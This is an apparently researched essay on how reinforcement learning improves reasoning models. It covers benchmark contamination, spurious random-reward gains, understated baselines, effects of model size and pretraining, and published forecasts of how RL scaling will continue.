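Another possibility is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test problems in pretraining. The 2025 study *Reasoning or Memorization?* gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and checked whether they could write the rest. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems and Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

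The reconstruction test is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the text of many problems, but it doesn't show that random rewards work by helping the model recall memorized solutions. The clean benchmark tests this more directly, although its problems may also differ from MATH-500 in other ways. AIME 2025, where the random-reward gains largely vanished, has the same limitation because it is much harder than MATH-500 as well as newer than the model.

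Some researchers reject both explanations. *Checking the Checkers* describes their argument that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and that strong models outside the Qwen family also gain from random rewards. It leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly reduces entropy, which makes the model more confident in its usual answers. It also reports that lowering entropy alone doesn't improve performance, and proposes a model of how random rewards can help without contamination. The researchers believe their training data is uncontaminated because none of it appears among the listed training sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument depends on the list being complete, and it covers only the training problems, not the test problems.

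In a better-controlled comparison, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. Everything else was the same, so the difference must come from the state of the model. This also suggests that a model's family is a poor predictor of how it will respond to training.

A further experiment replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the strings, and the pattern also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt can evidently elicit useful behaviour, which some random updates then reinforce.

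### Prompts and understated baselines

A prompt that can elicit useful behaviour during training can also elicit it during evaluation. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the researchers behind the random-reward study, reports that an unhelpful-looking prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt. This gain required no training and is almost as large as the one from random rewards.

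A weak evaluation prompt can greatly inflate the gain credited to reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 50% with the default prompt, 66% with a better one, and 73% after reinforcement learning. The published gain is 23 points, but changing the prompt alone would have produced 16 of them.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, for misreported baselines. They compare the reported starting scores with standard evaluations, one using no worked examples in the prompt and one using a few. They admit that comparing a trained model without examples to a starting model with examples is not entirely fair, but argue that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt without further training, which seems a reasonable minimum.

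An understated baseline also distorts a fitted curve. Suppose the ceiling in the invented example is 75%. The halfway point of the gain is 62.5% if the starting score is 50%, but 70.5% if it is 66%, and the run reaches 70.5% later. Using the incorrect 50% baseline therefore makes the total gain look nearly three times as large and C_mid look smaller, even if the ceiling stays the same.

Chance makes small gains even harder to interpret. When a model attempts each of the 30 problems on an AIME exam once, its score has a standard error of up to 9 points, so a 5-point gain in one evaluation is weak evidence of improvement. Repeated attempts reduce this error but don't measure the variation between training runs with different random seeds, which was large when Ackermann and colleagues repeated their whole training pipeline.

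### Model size

Comparing models within one family removes some of these differences. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO on about 50,000 maths problems. They measured the error rate L on 500 held-out problems and fitted

log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

Here X is either compute or the amount of training data. E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters, and k(N) determines how quickly its error falls. Using ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^(−k). The table converts the published data exponents into percentages.

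| Parameters | Error removed by ten times the data, base model | Error removed by ten times the data, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 billion | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 7 billion | 9.0% | 10.2% |
| 14 billion | 15.6% | 11.0% |

The same reinforcement learning removes almost ten times as much of the error in the largest base model as in the smallest. The increase with model size isn't steady, because the 1.5-billion-parameter base model learned faster than the 3-billion one, and the compute exponents show the same reversal. Tan and colleagues ran every configuration three times, so the reversal may be a property of that model rather than chance.

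They treated the number of parameters as the only variable and kept the rest of the recipe the same across sizes. They varied group size only on the 7-billion-parameter models, where the best value grew with compute. The table exaggerates the advantage of size if the shared settings suit large models better than small ones, and understates it if they suit small models better. Finding out would require tuning each size separately.

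Within this range, a larger model always had a lower error than a smaller one at the same compute. Pretraining studies usually find a trade-off, with small models doing better on small budgets. Tan and colleagues think this trade-off disappeared because developers had already spent far more compute pretraining the larger models, and the reinforcement-learning curves don't include that compute. They also doubted that the trend would continue indefinitely. In a later version of the study, with models of up to 72 billion parameters, the improvement in learning efficiency begins to level off.

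The number of distinct problems mattered less than the number of updates. With the total number of training samples fixed, repeating each problem up to 25 times hardly changed the final error, but repeating each one 100 times caused overfitting.

### Pretraining loss in a chess experiment

In released model families, size and pretraining change together. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects by training small language models on chess. The researchers pretrained each model on human games written as move sequences, then fine-tuned it on reasoning traces made of possible continuations. Finally, they trained it with GRPO on puzzles, with a reward of 1 only if every move was correct.

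In a study of ten chess models with 20 million parameters, researchers fitted a saturating curve to each reinforcement-learning run. The curves' ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47. A linear fit on pretraining loss explained 90% of this variation, with lower loss predicting a higher ceiling. By comparison, removing any one tested choice from the ScaleRL recipe changed its ceiling by no more than 0.02. However, the chess models differed far more in pretraining than two competing commercial models probably would, and a point on a chess benchmark isn't equivalent to a point on a maths benchmark.

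The experiment doesn't show whether the ceiling depends on the loss itself or only on the amount of pretraining. All ten models are the same size, so those trained on more games should also have lower losses. The rank correlation with the ceiling is −0.73 for loss and +0.73 for tokens per parameter, as expected if the two rank the models in exactly opposite order. The correlation is too weak to support the paper's claim that better pretraining gives strictly higher ceilings.

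Because of a software error, the models went through supervised fine-tuning without an intended extension to their encoding of token positions. Shen and colleagues found that adding it improved small models in particular, so the ceilings from 20-million-parameter models are the most likely to change if the error is corrected.

They could not fit ceilings for larger models, which would have needed roughly ten times more reinforcement-learning compute per run. Instead they fitted 36 runs at four sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters, with

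R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

R is the puzzle score, C is the reinforcement-learning compute in arithmetic operations, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. f is the score at a compute of 1e20, which rises as pretraining loss L falls. The slope g is the extra score from each tenfold increase in C. Depending on which model size was left out of the fit, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised g by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points.

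A better-pretrained model starts higher and improves faster, so someone who looked only at the steeper curve could wrongly credit it to a better algorithm. The formula predicts a held-out run with a typical error of 0.010 if the pretraining loss is known, and 0.019 if the loss must also be predicted. The error rose to 0.048 when the researchers left out every run of the largest size, so predictions for models larger than any in the fit deserve less trust.

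The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also changed with the budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the optimal share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. With small budgets, it was better to keep pretraining.

But extra pretraining and reinforcement learning improve different things. For the larger models, reinforcement learning raised the average pass rate but hardly changed the share of puzzles with at least one success in 16 attempts. On easy puzzles, it mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it also raised the probability of some correct moves from below 5%, but it made wrong moves more likely on other puzzles.

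Shen and colleagues then repeated part of the study on mathematics, using 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more tokens improved faster. This supports the chess result, but the checkpoints come from one training run of one model size, so loss and the amount of data again change together.

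### The supervised stage before reinforcement learning

Many teams fine-tune a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied this stage for Qwen2.5-7B. Their largest dataset contained 889,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They started reinforcement learning with DAPO from different points in the fine-tuning run and fitted a saturating curve to the average score on six maths benchmarks.

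Switching to reinforcement learning after 70 exaFLOPs (7e19 operations) of supervised training gave a ceiling of 80.7, compared with 84.0 after 698 exaFLOPs. If each ceiling comes from a single run, chance could explain much of the 3.3-point difference, but the early switch also did worse with the other datasets. Supervised training can also go on too long. On a set of 102,000 easy solutions, the ceiling fell sharply once the validation loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum.

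The improvement during reinforcement learning is misleading here. After 698 exaFLOPs, the model scored 77.3, which left 6.7 points to gain. The early checkpoint probably had slightly more to gain, since the model had reached only 74.1 even after 175 exaFLOPs. A team that judged its recipe by the points gained during reinforcement learning could therefore prefer the early switch, even though switching early leads to a lower ceiling.

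Ding and colleagues found that the lowest validation loss reached in supervised training predicts the later ceiling, with a correlation of −0.92 across datasets. They obtained −0.96 on Llama3.2-3B, using the best score within 200 steps of reinforcement learning instead of a fitted ceiling. Their Llama results show what this correlation mostly measures:

| Supervised dataset | Lowest validation loss | Score after supervised stage | Best score after reinforcement learning |
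|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 solutions | 0.71 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 102,000 easy solutions | 0.59 | 52.4 | 53.9 |
| 102,000 hard solutions | 0.50 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| 889,000 solutions | 0.44 | 67.7 | 70.4 |

Reinforcement learning added 0.8 to 2.7 points, while the supervised stage accounts for nearly all the difference between rows. Validation loss is useful for choosing a dataset, but these figures provide little evidence that it predicts how much reinforcement learning will add.

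Without a supervised stage, a version of DAPO raised Llama3.2-3B's score from 2.1 to only 3.0. On Qwen2.5-7B, it quickly reached about 71.5. The models differ in size as well as family, but readers would get very different impressions of the algorithm depending on which result a paper reported.

### Controls that separate the effects

The starting model can also reverse a comparison between algorithms, so researchers should test several model families early. Ding and colleagues tested UPT, a method that switches between imitating solutions and reinforcement learning. It did better than the other reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but worse than plain GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. Cheng and colleagues, who fitted the two Qwen3-14B curves, trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on identical maths problems. Both models improved at maths, but their scores on many other tasks changed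 in opposite directions.

Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the trained Qwen model solved problems in new ways. About 12.7% of its answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may not be new, since one that the original model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of 16-answer samples. Sampling more answers from the original model would be a simple control for claims that training taught it something new.

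The other controls work best together. The invented scores below are for one model tested before training, after training with random rewards, and after training with correct rewards. The "best prompt" is chosen separately for each version of the model, using problems that are not in the test.

| Test problems | Prompt | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark | Default | 50% | 70% | 78% |
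| Older benchmark | Best prompt | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| Written after the model's release | Best prompt | 40% | 41% | 52% |

The usual comparison, 50% with 78%, gives a gain of 28 points. Giving each version its best prompt reduces the gain to 10 points, 3 of which also appear with random rewards. On the new problems, training with correct rewards scored 11 points higher than training with random ones, so the model in this example did learn from the reward, but the 28-point figure greatly overstated how much.

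The random-reward run has to use the same clipping bound, number of updates and prompts as the main run, because each of these could change its result. Subtracting its gain from the main run's gain is only an approximation, since the two kinds of training may improve the same behaviour. Repeating the random-reward run with a single update per round of sampling would test the clipping explanation directly.

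A held-out validation set like the one used for ScaleRL shows whether the model has overfitted during reinforcement learning. But if the whole problem collection was public before pretraining, the model may have already seen the held-out problems, so researchers still need to test it on new ones. The new problems also need to match the old ones in difficulty, because otherwise a smaller gain could result from a harder test.

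These controls are practical for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, a random-reward control would double the compute for a single curve, and a second model family would double it again. A large study could run the random-reward control for only the first few thousand GPU-hours. This would detect quick gains like those in Qwen2.5-Math but could miss slower ones.

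## Forecasts of reasoning-model progress that rest on these curves

Researchers can check a small model's curve with a random-reward run or a second model family. People who forecast the progress of commercial reasoning models have much less evidence, mostly a few charts from product launches. They also have to decide which of three things a curve predicts.

Researchers may want to predict three things from a scaling curve. The first is how a single run will continue, such as what a run that scores 0.60 after 50,000 GPU-hours will score after 100,000. The second is how a fixed recipe will perform in new, larger runs. The third is how the best available recipe will improve as developers find better algorithms, fix errors and write new training problems. Forecasts of AI progress are mainly about the best recipe, but most published curves only show how single runs continue.

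Even for single runs, the tests extrapolate compute by a factor of three at most. Khatri and colleagues predicted a Llama-4 Scout run to 45,000 GPU-hours from its first 16,000. The tests on their longest run and on the two runs of Cheng and colleagues covered no more than a doubling of compute. By contrast, some of the forecasts below involve factors of 10,000 or more.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

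OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against inference compute, the compute the trained model uses to answer questions. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares the slopes of the two curves.

Both compute axes are logarithmic and span a factor of 100. OpenAI had removed the numbers, but a revised version of Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) includes a later copy with relative values that confirms the range. With 100 times the inference compute, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase. With 100 times the training compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.

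Ord treats the training slope as half the inference slope, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute, or about 4,300 times with the unrounded slope. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows a rise from 26% to 88% over a factor of 10,000, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the rise from 20% to 80%. Ord's figure is therefore a little high, but of the right order of magnitude.

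Ord's estimate for a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is less secure. Each such jump took about 100 times the pretraining compute, and two earlier studies estimate that matching it with inference takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. Ord doubles the exponent, from 10^3 to 10^6, to get 1,000,000 times the reinforcement-learning compute. This assumes that the ratio between two slopes measured on a school mathematics competition holds for capabilities in general. Ord knows of no training curves from OpenAI for other benchmarks.

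The o3 chart also combines results from two models, showing o1's training over a 1,000-fold increase in compute and then o3's over a further 10-fold increase. OpenAI has not published either model's training recipe. If o3's recipe was better, part of the final rise came from that, and the return on compute alone is even lower than Ord estimates.

Ord supports the ratio with charts of accuracy against answer length. o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, as expected if ten times the training compute is worth three times the inference compute. o3 also needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, but this comparison is weak evidence because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much more reinforcement learning GPT-5 had.

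Ord's argument about total training compute depends less on the exact slope. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, the same increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold rise. A launch chart suggested that xAI's Grok 4 had reached equal compute for the two by July 2025. In October, Ord expected a further tenfold increase to bring one more jump in reasoning, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". His November version allows for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

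### Small changes in slope, large changes in compute

*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) is a reply to Ord from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its main objection is that the evidence is thin, because Ord reads slopes from a few points and scaling trends often depend on details that outsiders can't see. It also points out that ScaleRL's slope is more than twice that of the GRPO recipe in the same study.

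Doubling the slope halves the number of factors of ten by which compute must grow. The 10,000-fold increase becomes 100-fold, and the 1,000,000-fold increase becomes 1,000-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, the 1,000,000-fold increase takes ten years and the 1,000-fold increase takes five.

The ScaleRL comparison shows that recipes can differ a lot, but we can't use it to estimate how much OpenAI's slope has improved, because its GRPO recipe became unstable and both recipes used far less compute than o3. The slope also depends on the compute range measured. With ScaleRL's published coefficients and an assumed starting pass rate of 0.30, going from 1,500 to 15,000 GPU-hours adds 22 points, but going on to 150,000 adds only 1 more.

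A better recipe can raise scores without changing the slope. If scores rise 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, a new recipe that reaches every score with a tenth of the compute adds 15 points at any given budget, but the next tenfold increase still adds 15. Developers would have to keep finding such improvements for scores to rise at the same pace without larger budgets.

Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful, which raises the cost of every query. But the cost of a given capability falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months. Ord's charts don't show this decline because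 they compare new models at release.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

A forecast can also start from how fast developers increase compute. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, from May 2025, Josh You notes that o3 came out four months after o1 and used ten times as much compute, which almost certainly refers to reinforcement-learning compute. Compute for the largest training runs was growing only about fourfold a year. Josh You therefore expected reinforcement-learning compute to catch up with total training compute, perhaps within a year, and then to grow at the slower rate.

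Josh You cites an estimate of 6e23 operations for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning and puts the largest training runs above 1e26. Taking 1e26 as the frontier, the gap is about 170-fold. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows 1,000-fold a year. With the frontier growing fourfold a year, the gap shrinks 250-fold a year and closes in about 11 months.

The forecast's starting point is uncertain. It estimates that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 20% as much compute as pretraining the base model, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These are different runs, but even a fivefold error would move the forecast date by less than four months. The growth rate matters more, and it comes from a single pair of models. If each tenfold increase in compute took eight months, the gap would take two and a half years to close.

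Under Ord's slope, this forecast implies a sharp slowdown. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points on an AIME-like benchmark, compute growing at the pace from o1 to o3 adds 45 points a year, while compute growing fourfold a year adds 9. Both figures exclude improvements in the recipe.

Josh You of Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's curves look roughly log-linear, but he did not fit a scaling law. He warns that a shortage of suitable problems or the cost of research experiments could stall scaling. He adds that most of the progress so far may have come from better data or algorithms, in which case progress could continue after compute growth slows.

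Benchmark scores are a poor guide to how much reinforcement learning a model has had. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra scores about as well as DeepSeek-R1 and used roughly a sixth of DeepSeek-R1's estimated reinforcement-learning compute, but Nvidia had first fine-tuned it on reasoning examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. A forecaster who plotted both models on one curve would mistake the benefit of those examples for efficient reinforcement learning.

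TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) turned You's statement that progress "may" slow into an expectation that it would. Eleven months later, a report listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics, driven by reasoning models. That finding is more consistent with Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, which had predicted much better results as laboratories raised their reinforcement-learning budgets by a few orders of magnitude.

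The acceleration is evidence against the headline, but only weak evidence against You's argument. Capability metrics reflect the combined effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference and recipe changes, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether reinforcement-learning compute has caught up.

### Log-linear claims from Meta and Anthropic

In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta reports that its reasoning model's performance on the training data grows log-linearly with reinforcement-learning steps, measured both by the average pass rate and by the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on held-out tasks also rises smoothly, and Meta calls the gains predictable.

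The held-out result matters more, but Meta doesn't report using the earlier part of the run to forecast the later part, and a smooth curve alone doesn't show that such a forecast would have worked.

Meta measures compute in steps, and its training also penalizes long reasoning. On some evaluations, including the AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to use far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again. The compute per step therefore changed during the run. In an invented example, if answers average 20,000 tokens for the first 1,000 steps and 8,000 for the next 1,000, the number of steps doubles but the number of generated tokens rises only 1.4-fold. If compute is proportional to tokens, the curve over that stretch is about twice as steep when plotted against compute as when plotted against steps.

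In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, Patel remarks that reinforcement learning has no publicly known scaling law. Khatri and colleagues had published one four months earlier, but laboratories have not released comparable fits for their leading models. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replies that performance is log-linear in training time on a wide variety of tasks, as it was in pretraining. He gives no slope or compute range, so outsiders can't check the claim.

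| Forecast or claim | Curve assumed | Compute range | Recipe published | Choices that could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Log-linear | 100-fold for o1, 10,000-fold for o1 and o3 together | No | Recipe changes between models, answer length |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Roughly log-linear, not fitted | 10-fold from o1 to o3, plus estimates for other models | Only for some of the other models | Training problems, earlier fine-tuning |
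| Meta | Log-linear in steps | Not given | No | Length penalty, batch size, task mix |
| Amodei, speaking to Patel | Log-linear in training time | Not given | No | Task mix, starting model |

Ord and Amodei agree that the curve is log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This looks like steady progress to a company that can keep increasing its budget tenfold, and like steeply falling returns to one that can't. Ord and Amodei disagree about how much each tenfold increase adds and how many more of them developers can afford.

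### A forecast of 0.52

The precision fix in the ScaleRL study shows how a careful forecast can go wrong. Before the fix, the curve for the starting recipe had a fitted ceiling of 0.52, so a forecaster who had only that curve would have predicted 0.52 or less for 16,000 GPU-hours or any larger budget. The fix raised the fitted ceiling to 0.61.

From a pass rate of 0.30, the old curve predicts a gain of at most 22 points, to 0.52, however much compute is used. The new curve raises that limit to 31 points, or 0.61. ScaleRL, which includes the fix, passes 0.52 after about 4,050 GPU-hours, according to its published coefficients.

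The forecaster would have underestimated the next recipe and also overestimated how well the original run would continue. The old curve predicts a slow approach to 0.52, but the starting recipe was too unstable for long runs.

A wider error bar wouldn't have helped much. The study's margin of 0.02 would have given a range of 0.50 to 0.54, but that margin comes from repeated runs of one recipe, so it doesn't include the effect of a change that nobody has tried.

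Khatri and colleagues in fact label their equation as applying to a "fixed model and training data". Each recipe i has its own curve R_i(C), and the best score available at compute C is

best(C) = max over known recipes of R_i(C)

A fitted ceiling applies to only one recipe's curve. The best available score may keep rising as new recipes are added, even if every individual curve levels off. In the ScaleRL study, the precision fix and later changes, including a different starting model, raised the highest fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.71. The first curve gave no indication of how much the later changes would raise the ceiling.

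The nine-point rise may overstate what precision contributes in general, since removing the precision fix from the full ScaleRL recipe hardly changed the ceiling. But that result makes the original forecast look worse, because the rest of the recipe could apparently overcome the same limit without the fix. The 0.52 ceiling was therefore not a limit of the model or the training problems.

### When poor tuning looks like a plateau

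A curve can also level off because someone tuned the largest run badly. In the invented example below, a well-tuned recipe gains 15 points from every tenfold increase in compute. At 1,000 times the starting compute, the developer uses poor settings that triple the compute needed to reach any given score. This lowers the run's score by 15 × log₁₀(3), or about 7 points.

| Relative compute | Score with good settings | Score the developer sees |
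|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 45% | 45% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 68% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 72% (forecast) |

The last measured gain is about 8 points instead of 15. If later gains keep shrinking at that rate, the next tenfold increase adds 4 points and the score never exceeds about 76%. The developer would probably decide that further scaling isn't worth the money, although better settings would reach 75% at the current budget and 90% at the next.

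A threefold penalty is realistic, because quadrupling the batch without raising the learning rate would require about 2.8 times as many rollouts if the penalty in the Tencent experiments applied to each doubling. Large runs usually have larger batches, and few teams can afford to repeat a large run with a different learning rate.

Poor tuning of the small runs has the opposite effect. If OpenAI was still learning how to train reasoning models when it collected the first points on the o1 curve, those scores are too low and the slope is too steep. Ord's estimate could therefore be wrong in either direction.

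The share of answers that hit the length limit is easy to monitor and can warn that a run is failing. Khatri and colleagues report that in stable ScaleRL runs on the 8-billion-parameter model, this share stayed below 5% for most of training, well under the level at which the starting recipe broke down. A launch chart that included it would help readers tell a failing run from a real plateau, although they still couldn't tell whether a stable run's learning rate was too low.

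### Falling returns and immature recipes

The case for steeply falling returns is strong when the recipe stays the same. According to the fitted curve, the second half of the 100,000 GPU-hour ScaleRL run added only about 1.6 points. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining, because the model may write thousands of tokens before receiving a single score. Better tuning won't change this. He adds that rival laboratories' models are about as good as OpenAI's, which suggests none of them has found a much better way to scale.

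The argument that the recipes were immature is also strong, as the precision fix shows. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had little reason to optimize reinforcement learning for o1 and o3, when it was a small part of the total cost, and that better and more varied training tasks have probably raised the returns since then.

Large improvements can also come late in a technology's development. Meta says nine months of work on its pretraining methods let it match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Pretraining was already a mature field, though Maverick may have been an easy model to beat.

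The two views conflict less than they seem to, because returns to compute can fall under a fixed training recipe while an immature field may still find a much better one. Ord's evidence gives good reason to doubt that another millionfold increase in compute will be worthwhile. It is much weaker evidence about how fast reasoning models will improve, since that also depends on changes to the recipe. But a team can make a change such as fixing a rounding error only once, and nobody knows how many improvements of that size remain.

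Researchers could measure how recipes improve over time by running the best public recipe from each of several years on the same starting model, with new problems and the same tuning effort. Five recipes at 16,000 GPU-hours each would take 80,000 GPU-hours, not counting tuning, which is less than the longest ScaleRL run. The results would give forecasters a curve for the best available recipe over time, which none of the published charts provides.
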